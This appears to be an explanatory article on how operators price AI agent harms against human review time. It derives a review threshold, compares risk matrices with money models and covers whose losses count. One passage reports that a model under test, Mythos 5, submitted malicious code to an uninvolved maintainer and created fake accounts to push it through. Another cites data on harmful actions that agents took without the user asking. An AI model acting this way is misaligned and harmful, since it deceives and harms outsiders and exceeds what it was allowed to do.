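# Pricing AI agent harms and human review time in common units

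## How a review threshold works and why it needs a common unit

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that acts on other software as well as producing text. For example, when a customer asks for help, the agent might look up the order, issue a payment, change a database entry or send an email. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its rules. An operator can let the agent take some actions alone and make it wait for a person before taking others. The point where the agent waits is called an approval step, or approval gate. A review is a human check of one proposed action before it takes effect.

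Reviews prevent harm but take people's time. To decide which actions are worth reviewing, the operator has to weigh harms such as a leaked customer file or an injured patient against a few minutes of a reviewer's day and a customer's wait, even though these are not obviously comparable.

Guidance for agent developers tends to start with the kind of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit human confirmation before irreversible steps such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. Its escalation rule also sends an action to a human when the agent's estimated chance of success falls below a cut-off or the action costs more than a spending limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which one set of rules blocks some actions outright, another passes the low-risk ones, and the rest go to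 a human. Someone still has to choose the cut-off, the spending limit and what counts as low-risk.

An operator could avoid choosing what to review by reviewing nothing or everything, but both policies waste money. If it reviews nothing, it bears the cost of every mistake the agent makes, including those a glance would have caught. Reviewing everything means paying a person to look over all the work it bought the agent to do, and it may get less protection than it pays for. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* uses "approval fatigue" for what happens when prompts come too often and people click approve by reflex. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can degrade review quality.

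In a hypothetical example, a firm that delivers home medical equipment uses an agent to serve its customers. The agent can issue an $80 refund, send out a file of 5,000 customer records, or cancel a delivery to a patient. One review costs $5, of which $3 is for reviewer time and $2 is for the delay to the user.

### Deriving the threshold

The rule uses four quantities. The error probability, p, is the chance that a proposed action is wrong. The loss, L, is the value of the harm if a wrong action goes through. The review cost, c, is the value of everything one review uses up. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong actions that a review stops.

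Suppose the operator lets the action through unchecked. With probability p it is wrong and costs L, so the expected loss (the average over many actions of the same sort) is pL. If the operator orders a review instead, it pays c for certain, and a wrong action still slips past the reviewer with probability 1 − d. The expected cost is then c + p(1 − d)L. The review is the cheaper course when

c + p(1 − d)L < pL,

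and subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves

pdL > c.

The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent. Dividing by dL gives the review threshold, the error probability above which a review pays for itself:

p* = c / (dL).

With a perfect reviewer, d = 1 and the threshold p* is c/L. This equals 1/R, where R is the cost ratio L/c, the loss from one wrong action measured in reviews. If dL is less than c, the threshold is above 1 and no action of that kind is worth reviewing, however doubtful it looks.

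Suppose the invented firm's agent pays an $80 refund that the firm did not owe, and the firm gets half of it back, so L = $40. With a perfect reviewer, R is 8 and p* is 5/40, or 12.5%. A $5 review is therefore worthwhile for a refund with a 20% chance of being wrong, which carries an expected loss of $8, but not for one with a 5% chance, which carries an expected loss of $2. Irreversibility affects the calculation only through L. If the firm could recover nothing, L would be $80 and the threshold would be 6.25%. If reviewers caught only four in five wrong refunds, the threshold would rise to about 15.6%, because each review would prevent less loss on average.

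To estimate how much money the rule saves, suppose the firm's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 900 have a 2% chance of being wrong and 100 have a 30% chance (these figures are also invented). Suppose also that reviewers catch every error.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Review none | $0 | $1,920 | $1,920 |
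| Review the 100 doubtful ones | $500 | $720 | $1,220 |

The whole saving comes from the difference between the two groups, so a threshold is useful only to an operator that can tell a risky action from a safe one. If all the refunds had been equally doubtful, one of the first two policies would have been the best available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches that result with a small cost model. When errors do not spread from one action to the next and every action carries the same expected harm, the cheapest policy is to review everything if that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise.

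### Only the ratio matters

Multiplying c and L by the same number leaves p* unchanged, because the number cancels. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, noted that scaling all the costs in any decision by a positive constant changes the unit of account but not the best choice. Elkan also noted that a cost need not be money and could be wasted time or the severity of an illness. The medical equipment firm could therefore keep its books in dollars or in reviewer minutes. It could also use one review as the unit, in which case the loss from a wrong refund is eight reviews. Doubling the price of a harm changes the threshold exactly as much as halving the review cost.

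The firm has to put the harm and the review time in the same unit, because forty dollars divided by three minutes is not a probability. The $5 already required a conversion, since it adds a reviewer's working time to a customer's waiting time, and somebody had to decide what the customer's wait was worth. The harm from the refund needed no conversion because it was already money. The other two actions cause other kinds of harm. Wrongly sending out 5,000 customer records reduces those customers' privacy, and cancelling the wrong delivery may harm a patient's health. The threshold for each action is 5/L, which the firm can't calculate until privacy and bodily harm have prices.

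Costs in a common unit must also be measured from a common baseline. Elkan's example is a cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data, in which refusing a good borrower costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. The 1 is forgone profit and the 5 is lost money, so they are measured from different baselines. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Suppose a bank has four applicants, one for each combination of decision and outcome. It loses 5 on the bad borrower it lends to, earns 1 on the good borrower it lends to, and neither gains nor loses on the two it refuses, so it ends 4 down. If it instead lends to four borrowers who all repay, it ends 4 up. The true difference is 8, but the difference calculated from the table is 6. For a review, the safe baseline is the outcome when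 the reviewer stops the wrong action, and L is how much worse the outcome is when nobody stops it.

### Where the rule came from

The rule for a review threshold first appeared in engineering research on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may "reject" an input, or decline to classify it, and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Within months, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule: the system should reject an input whenever the probability of error exceeds a limit set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. They also cited a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition, so the rule may be older than its usual date of 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021),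 surveys the later research and explains that rejected cases can go to a human expert, who then handles only a small number.

If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, Chow's rule is to predict only when confidence exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying this rule doesn't require an exact confidence estimate. If c is 0.2, confidence levels of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision because both exceed 80%. Likewise, the refund agent's operator only needs to know whether a given refund falls above or below 12.5%.

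Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the disease. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer first described a treatment threshold in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives its classic form, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Reviewing a wrong action has a net benefit of dL − c, and reviewing a right one does a harm of c. Substituting these for B and H gives exactly the review threshold, c/(dL).

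*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's better-known paper, added the option of a diagnostic test, which created a second threshold. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only in between. Approval gates also have an upper threshold, though operators may think of it as a ban. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, and V the cost of refusing an action that was right. A perfect review costs c and a blind refusal costs (1 − p)V on average, so blocking the action without review is cheaper once p exceeds 1 − c/V.

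In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied the same approach to software that acts for its user. It described LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, then found the probabilities at which the best choice changed from doing nothing to asking and from asking to acting. Users could also set those two probabilities by hand, but Horvitz observed that anyone who does so implicitly assumes some set of values.

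Elkan's 2001 paper brought the general case into machine learning and pointed out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, which accuracy scores tend to obscure. Similarly, at a 12.5% threshold, most of the refunds sent to a reviewer may well be correct, and this doesn't mean the threshold is wrong.

### Biased confidence and fallible reviewers

*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) restates the rule for agents built on language models. A person delegates a yes-or-no task to an agent, which makes a prediction and estimates its own probability of being correct. The agent then either acts on the prediction or escalates to the person, who is assumed never to err. Escalating costs c in labour, acting wrongly costs L, and acting correctly costs nothing. The paper's first theorem assumes that the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated,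 so that predictions held with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Under that assumption, the agent minimises expected cost by acting only when its confidence is at least 1 − c/L. For the refund, this confidence threshold is 87.5%, which is equivalent to the 12.5% error threshold.

The second theorem concerns an agent whose confidence is off by a constant amount. An agent that overrates itself by ten points and uses the 87.5% rule will issue refunds that are as low as 77.5% likely to be right. At that margin, the firm accepts an expected loss of $9 to save a $5 review. An agent that underrates itself by ten points will escalate refunds that are up to 97.5% likely to be right, and at that margin the firm spends $5 to prevent an expected loss of $1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Their proof weights each step away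 from the best threshold by the share of cases there, so the added cost depends on how many cases are near the threshold. A ten-point bias would cost the firm nothing if every refund were either almost certainly right or probably wrong.

Language models' actual bias is less regular than the bias the theorem assumes. The two researchers tested eight models, none of them still current, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed widely in how sure they had to be before they would act, even when told how accurate they were. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but on particular sets of cases its estimate was up to 38 points too low (loan approvals) or 27 points too high (toxic comments).

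*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a bound that covers uneven errors like these, because it depends on the average size of the error, so overestimates do not cancel underestimates. An agent that applies the right threshold to mistaken beliefs loses at most L times that average. If the refund agent's beliefs are off by five percentage points on average, the firm loses at most $2 per refund.

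Shaikh studies an agent that can hand a task to a stronger model partway through its work. As evidence comes in, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, it should escalate if that probability is below q − c/L, where q is the probability that the stronger model gets the answer right. Equivalently, it should escalate if its probability of error is above (1 − q) + c/L. The algebra would be the same if the task went to a person instead. If the firm's reviewers were right 95% of the time (another invented figure), the refund threshold would rise from 12.5% to 17.5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at the same condition for people who check data fields that software has read from documents.

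This differs slightly from the formula with d in it. Shaikh and the document study give the reviewer the same error rate for every case, so sending up a case where the agent is less likely to err than the reviewer raises the chance of error, even if the review is free. A fixed error rate suits a reviewer who redoes the task from scratch, while the catch rate suits one who can only approve or stop what the agent proposes, because that reviewer can't let through more errors than the agent made. The second kind of reviewer can still stop a correct action, and an operator whose reviewers often do this should add the average cost of these mistakes to c.

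### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs p, but an operator has only an estimate of it. The worst estimates are confident and wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failing cases were changed this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the changed cases looked safe. No choice of threshold fixes this problem. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a model's predictions may also be inaccurate for inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the refund agent receives a new kind of request, that alone may justify a review.

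The firm can define a "wrong" cancellation of a delivery in either of two ways, as long as it keeps to one. If a wrong cancellation is one the patient did not want, L has to be an average over the patients who come to harm and the many who do not. If it is one that injures somebody, p is much smaller and L is the full loss from an injury. If the firm mixes the two definitions, it could count the injury twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of the same mistake in medicine, where the threshold fails when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent.

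The derivation also treats each action in isolation. Reviewers share a queue, so a minute spent on one refund delays everything behind it by a minute. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore sets the cost of a reviewer's time equal to the extra waiting it creates, which makes c depend on how much the operator is already sending to review. Errors may also be connected, when one action builds on an earlier wrong one.

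Lastly, the rule compares averages. Forty dollars per wrong refund is sensible for a firm that issues thousands of refunds, because its losses average out over the year. A leak of 5,000 customer records may happen once or never, and if a single leak could close the firm, its owners have reason to pay for reviews at error probabilities well below p*.

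## Choosing between a risk matrix and a money model

An operator needs a figure for L to calculate the review threshold, but seldom has one for a new agent. It can rate the agent's actions as low, medium or high risk, or estimate the losses in money. Ratings take far less work, but an operator can't divide $5 by a rating, so if it uses ratings it has to set its approval rules some other way.

### Building a matrix

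Risks are usually rated with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity categories. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) describes how oil and gas companies make one. They choose the number of rows, columns and colours, list possible bad outcomes, estimate the probability and consequence of each, place each in a cell, and rank the outcomes by cell. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means somebody must act.

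For agent approvals, green can mean that the agent acts alone, yellow that a human reviews the action, and red that the system blocks it. The invented medical equipment firm might draw this grid:

| Chance the action is wrong | Minor loss (under $100) | Serious loss ($100 to $10,000) | Severe loss (over $10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Review | Block | Block |
| 1% to 10% | Act alone | Review | Block |
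| Under 1% | Act alone | Act alone | Review |

A refund that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and would lose $40 if it were, belongs in the top left cell, so a reviewer sees it. Sending out customer records belongs in the bottom right cell if the agent very rarely gets it wrong, and it also gets a review. Both results look sensible.

Many risk matrices label their columns only with words, so the operator sets no explicit prices but still has to compare different harms. If the firm puts a leak of 5,000 records and an injured patient in the same "severe" column, it has treated them as roughly equal. Whoever words the scale makes that comparison, and usually nobody writes down the reasons. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, criticises an engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, for putting annoyances, lost functions and safety failures on one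 severity scale from 1 to 10.

### Cox's objections

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, made the best-known case against the method. One objection is range compression, giving the same rating to very different risks. In the middle cell of the firm's grid, the expected loss runs from $1 (1% of $100) to $1,000 (10% of $10,000). Every action there gets a $5 review, though the review can save at most $1 at the bottom of the range and $1,000 at the top. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

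A risk matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one of the firm's actions has a 0.9% chance of causing a $9,000 loss, and another has a 12% chance of causing a $150 loss. The expected losses are $81 and $18, yet the grid lets the agent take the first action alone and blocks the second. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour rates as medium, and a leak of ten pounds once a week rates as high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. Both leaks fall in the top frequency category, so the rating doesn't reflect how much more often the small one happens. A matrix can underrate a small mistake that an agent makes thousands of times a month for the same reason.

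Redrawing the grid can't remove these reversals entirely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with equal expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, which has to cut through cells because their edges are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore required only that every red risk exceed every green one, that a steady rise from green to red pass through some intermediate colour, and that equal risks share a colour at the two extremes. For a 3×3 grid with three colours, only one pattern meets these conditions, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red, and the rest yellow.

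That pattern would be a poor approval rule for the invented firm, because the agent could send out customer records unchecked whenever the chance of error was under 1%. The theorem also assumes that severity has a maximum, but the "over $10,000" category has none. A 0.5% chance of losing $1 million (an expected loss of $5,000) would be green, while an 11% chance of losing $11,000 (an expected loss of $1,210) would be red.

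The reversals are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Cox's example is a 2×2 grid that rates a hazard medium if either its frequency or its severity is high, and low if neither is. Both are scored from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.15 and severity 0.6 is then medium, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.09. A hazard with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.4 is low, and its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a lower risk than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

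Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether this happens with real data. They placed 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit in a matrix, using Canadian figures on how common each one was. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox had warned about. The low category covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread, so range compression was obvious. But the matrix did not put any of the 12 in the wrong category relative to another. Vatanpour and colleagues got a reversal only after they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The test was small, and most of the infections were rated low, but it suggests that Cox's worst case is less common in practice than one might expect from the algebra.

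Cox's objection about spending matters most for approvals. A rating leaves out the cost of a remedy and how much loss it would prevent. Suppose the firm has two kinds of action in the middle cell, one with a 9% chance of a $9,000 loss and one with a 1.5% chance of a $150 loss. With perfect reviewers, a $5 review gains $805 on average for the first and loses $2.75 on average for the second. Because both are rated "medium", a manager with one spare reviewer would have no reason to prefer either.

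### Scores that depend on how someone numbers the grid

Many organisations turn the categories into numbers and multiply them. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, tested this practice on a published drilling example. The matrix scored both probability and cost from 1 to 6:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1m to $5m | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2m |
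| Well-control problem | 10% | $5m to $20m | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25m |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20m | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5m |

The expected losses use the midpoints that Thomas and colleagues chose, including $50 million for a blowout. The blowout has the largest expected loss but the lowest score. Some companies number their categories the other way, with 1 as the worst, which changes the scores to 6, 8 and 5 and moves the blowout from last place to first. Small changes in the category boundaries also reordered the list. Because the top cost category has no upper limit, a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss get the same score.

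Thomas and colleagues then examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices and showed one in use. Every paper broke at least one of Cox's rules. In the six papers with enough detail to check, 83% of the probability scores were in the middle of the scale, which compresses the range further. They did not measure whether the companies made worse decisions, and they found no study in which matrices had improved decisions.

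### How people read them

One defence of the matrix is that people understand it at a glance. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two online experiments with members of the British public. The first randomly assigned 1,426 people to read about imaginary flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Each person answered 18 questions about which risk was greater or which had fallen further. Readers of the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and readers of the text averaged 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers of the matrix with growing cells averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant advantage over text.

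The second experiment, with 1,273 other people, varied the labels. Each step up either scale meant a fivefold increase, and the instructions told everyone so. Some people saw the steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Scores averaged 7.61 with the first set and 10.39 with the second. The second group still scored clearly higher when Sutherland and colleagues dropped the questions that people could answer by reading the labels. Many people apparently read a 1-to-5 scale as equal steps even when told otherwise. Most participants had never used a matrix, and each grid held only one or two risks, so experienced risk managers may do better.

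Colour may introduce a bias too. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Which risk should I fix?*, summarise later experiments in which people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people showed the strongest preference. On the invented firm's grid, cutting the error probability of an action with a $90 loss from 11% to 9% moves the action from "review" to "act alone" and reduces the expected loss by $1.80. Cutting the probability from 9% to 2% reduces the expected loss by $6.30, but the action stays in "act alone".

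### Estimating the loss in money

The main alternative in information security is Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. An analyst estimates a range for how many times a loss event happens in a year and a range for how much each one costs. The FAIR Institute's *Drawing FAIR™ Conclusions from Cyentia’s Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS)* describes six forms of loss that the analyst estimates for an event, such as response costs and fines. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range, multiplies them to get a yearly loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can plot the results as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the year's losses will exceed any chosen amount.

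Suppose the invented firm applies this to cancelled deliveries and, for now, counts only the cost of fixing mistakes, not any injury to the patient. It is 90% confident that the agent will make between 10 and 40 wrong cancellations a year, and 90% confident that the average cost of fixing one will be between $100 and $1,000. If both quantities follow lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, the expected loss is about $8,830 a year. The firm has a 61% chance of losing more than $5,000 in a year, a 29% chance of losing more than $10,000, and an 8% chance of losing more than $20,000.

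The approval rule uses the loss per mistake, which averages about $404. With perfect reviewers and a $5 review, p* is about 1.2%. If the agent cancels 2,000 deliveries a year, about 22 of them wrongly, the average error probability is 1.1%. Reviewing every cancellation would cost $10,000 to prevent $8,830 of expected loss, so on these costs alone the firm should review only the more doubtful ones. Even a small expected cost from injuries could justify reviewing them all.

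The threshold should be calculated from the average cost of a mistake, which is $404 here. FAIR analysts also report the most likely value, because a few extreme outcomes can pull the average up. The most likely cost here is about $194, and using it would put the threshold at 2.6%, more than twice as high as the threshold based on the average. The most likely cost may still help a manager picture a typical mistake.

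A decision based on a simulation still requires judgement. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) simulated what earthquakes might cost an organisation over 20 years. The risk was significant if the decision maker counted any cost above 20 units as a loss, but not if the threshold was above about 27.8, even though the simulated costs were the same.

There is little evidence that money models predict losses better than ratings do. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the FAIR money model, points to a study of tens of thousands of cyber incidents whose losses were too uneven for one flat price per leaked record. That supports using ranges, but it doesn't test whether people who use FAIR forecast more accurately. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* reports research in which most ways of classifying cyber incidents did little to improve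 loss forecasts. One classification that combined the type of attack with the importance of the target improved them modestly, but the gain passed only the weaker of two standard significance tests. These results are a reason to be cautious about relying on categories, and they also suggest that good inputs for a money model will be hard to find.

The better argument for a money model is that an operator can check its estimates against what happened. If the operator forecasts 10 to 40 wrong cancellations in a year and counts 90, it knows which estimate to change. A "medium" rating in a risk matrix can be checked this way only if someone wrote down what "medium" meant.

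### The case for the matrix

Julian Talbot (2018), writing for risk practitioners, argues that risk matrices keep a workshop focused, make priorities somewhat consistent and produce timely results, and that the discussion is sometimes more valuable than the rating. He adds elsewhere that matrices can be cost-effective when time or money is short or the risk is simple, and that the published criticisms barely consider this. An operator with sixty kinds of agent action and no incident records could rate them all in an afternoon, while simulating all sixty would take far longer and most of the simulations would be based on guesses.

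Those guesses would also look more reliable than they are. The $8,830 above comes from two invented ranges and an assumed curve, but it is so exact that readers could think it came from financial records. A firm that knows only that a mistake would be "bad, but not ruinous" may do better to say that than to give a dollar figure.

But people who rate risks in words can disagree without noticing. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave "very likely" values from 43% to 99%, even though they had guidelines defining it as a probability above 90%. Sutherland and colleagues accept that numbers on a scale can suggest too much precision, but consider vague language the greater danger. They note that intelligence analysts have used "serious possibility" for chances anywhere from 20% to 80%. Workshop participants who quickly agree on "medium" may likewise mean different things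 by it. Writing a wide numerical range beside each word takes little time and shows participants where they disagree while they can still discuss it.

### How many 7s equal a 10

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows both the use and the limits of a scale without prices. In Claude Code, a programming agent, the user approves actions one by one in manual mode. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. A 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A second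 scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison does not require specific prices. Suppose each grade k has a price v(k), with v(0) = 0 and higher grades costing more. If each session counts once, at its worst grade, the average harm per session is the sum, over grades 1 to 10, of v(k) − v(k−1) multiplied by the share of sessions graded k or above. If auto mode has the smaller share at every grade, every term in its sum is smaller, so its average harm is lower whatever the prices are. However, Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random in this comparison, and it graded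 only flagged sessions, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap.

An operator deciding which actions to review needs prices. Suppose a harm graded 7 costs $10,000. With a $5 review and a perfect reviewer, review is worth its cost when the probability of that harm exceeds 0.05%. For a harm graded 10, the threshold is 0.005% if the harm is as bad as ten 7s, and 0.00005% if it is as bad as a thousand 7s. The grades are consistent with either ratio because they only rank harms. Dividing 10 by 7 would make the loss of all a company's source code about 1.4 times as bad as some deleted database rows, a ratio nobody intended. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote similarly warns that, in a risk matrix, no particular number of low risks adds up to a medium one.

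### When each format is enough

A matrix is enough for an approval rule when everything in a cell falls on the same side of the threshold. An operator can check this by writing the range of expected losses in each cell. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* illustrates a simpler method, which multiplies the midpoints of the two categories. For the centre of the firm's grid that gives 5.5% of $5,050, or about $278, and hides the actions that aren't worth a $5 review. Multiplying the ends of the categories keeps them visible:

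| Chance the action is wrong | Under $100 | $100 to $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | $0 to $100 | $10 to $10,000 | Over $1,000 |
| 1% to 10% | $0 to $10 | $1 to $1,000 | Over $100 |
| Under 1% | $0 to $1 | $0 to $100 | $0 upwards, no limit |

With perfect reviewers and a $5 review, three cells always justify a review, one never does, and the other five contain some actions that do and some that don't. If the firm moves the first boundary from $100 to $50 and adds another at $500, the grid has twelve cells and only four are mixed. The firm can then limit its money estimates to the actions in those four. Anthropic's advice that people should still check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves doesn't require an exact estimate either. A destroyed database clearly costs more than a few minutes of an engineer's time, so the check is worthwhile as long as the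 chance of error isn't minute.

Some decisions need money estimates throughout. An operator deciding how many reviewers to hire has to add up losses across thousands of small actions, and ratings can't be added. The bottom right cell of any grid is also a problem, because its range has no upper limit. Sending out the invented firm's customer records falls in that cell, so it needs its own money estimate.

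## Deciding whose losses count

A money estimate for the leaked customer records depends on whose losses the operator counts. If 5,000 customers suffer and none of them sues, the leak may cost the operator little and the customers a great deal. Before estimating L, the operator therefore has to decide whether to count only its own losses or society's as well.

The private cost of a wrong action is what the operator loses. The external cost is what everyone else loses, including users and third parties (people who are neither operator nor user). The social cost is the sum of the two. Transfers, which are payments that make one person poorer and another richer by the same amount, cancel out of the social cost.

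### Refunds, fines and compensation

A wrong $80 refund costs the invented medical equipment firm $40, because the firm gets half of it back and the customer keeps the rest. Society is no poorer, apart from the time people spend sorting it out, so an operator using strictly social prices would hardly ever pay $5 to review a refund. Few firms would accept that. A firm can reasonably refuse to count a customer's gain from money the firm did not owe, but it should then admit that it reviews refunds to protect itself.

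A fine is also a transfer. If a regulator fines the firm $100,000 over the leak, that money moves from the firm to the treasury. The social cost of the leak is the harm to the customers plus the hours that staff, lawyers and officials spend on the case, whatever the size of the fine.

Compensation is easier to get wrong, because it accompanies a real loss of about the same size. Suppose a wrongly cancelled delivery costs a patient $20,000 in medical bills and lost income, the firm compensates the patient in full, and its lawyers charge $3,000 (all invented figures):

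| | Patient | Firm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | −$20,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Compensation | +$20,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| Lawyers' work | $0 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Total | $0 | −$23,000 | −$23,000 |

The social cost is $23,000. Adding the patient's $20,000 injury to the firm's $23,000 bill would give $43,000 and count the injury twice. A safe method is to add the operator's losses, including any compensation it pays, to the victims' uncompensated losses.

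### Two thresholds for one action

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a different mistake by an agent costs its operator $1,000 and outsiders $50,000 before anyone pays compensation. If the reviewer is perfect and a review costs $5, the private threshold is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the social threshold is 5/51,000, or about 0.01%. An operator that counts only its own losses will not review actions whose error probability lies between the two thresholds.

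If the agent takes 10,000 such actions a year, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it will make about ten mistakes. Reviewing all the actions would cost $50,000 and save the operator $10,000, so if the operator counts only its own losses, it should skip the review. The outsiders would then lose $500,000.

The $5 review cost also includes a loss to someone other than the operator, because $2 of it is for the user's delay. An operator that ignored everyone else's losses would count only the $3 of reviewer time, plus any business it lost from impatient users, so its threshold would be closer to 0.3%. Counting a customer's wait as a cost of review while leaving a stranger's injury out of L would be odd.

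The people harmed may have no dealings with the operator. In October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described how a model under test, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to an uninvolved software maintainer and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but if it had succeeded, most of the costs would not have appeared on the operator's books.

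### How the law closes part of the gap

The law can make outsiders' losses the operator's own by requiring the operator to pay for them. When outsiders bear most of the harm, even partial liability moves the operator's threshold a long way. If the outsiders in the $50,000 example recover everything, the operator's L becomes $51,000 and the two thresholds coincide. If they recover half, its threshold is about 0.019%, and if they recover a tenth, it is about 0.083%.

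Under the law of negligence, the operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave the best-known formula for what reasonable care requires. A barge called the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier in January 1944 with nobody aboard. After a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, the barge broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the hull. It sank with its cargo of flour, although nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat if anyone had noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

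B < PL.

If B is the cost of a review, this formula is the review rule for a perfect reviewer. L includes injury to other people, so the formula uses something close to a social price.

The formula has no catch rate, but Hand dealt with the same problem in his judgment. He accepted that an attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest. But an attendant could have called for help before it sank. The owner therefore recovered all of the collision damages but had to bear a third of the sinking damages. Similarly, an operator that skipped a review could argue that a reviewer would have missed the mistake anyway.

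Hand put no figures into the formula and denied that any general rule could determine when an attendant must be aboard. Courts still work this way. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), American negligence cases depend on the costs and benefits of one further precaution, and a certificate showing that the defendant met some technical standard almost never decides the case. An operator can't calculate exactly what a court will require, but a written approval rule that set L at $1,000 and left out a known $50,000 loss would be awkward to defend.

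Under negligence law, some victims also bear their own losses. If an action's error probability is below the social threshold, the operator has no duty to review it, and a victim of an error gets nothing. Other victims never claim. A $50,000 harm may be spread across 5,000 people who lose $10 each, few of whom would hire a lawyer. And an operator with only $20,000 can't pay $50,000, even if a court orders it to.

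### Product liability in the European Union

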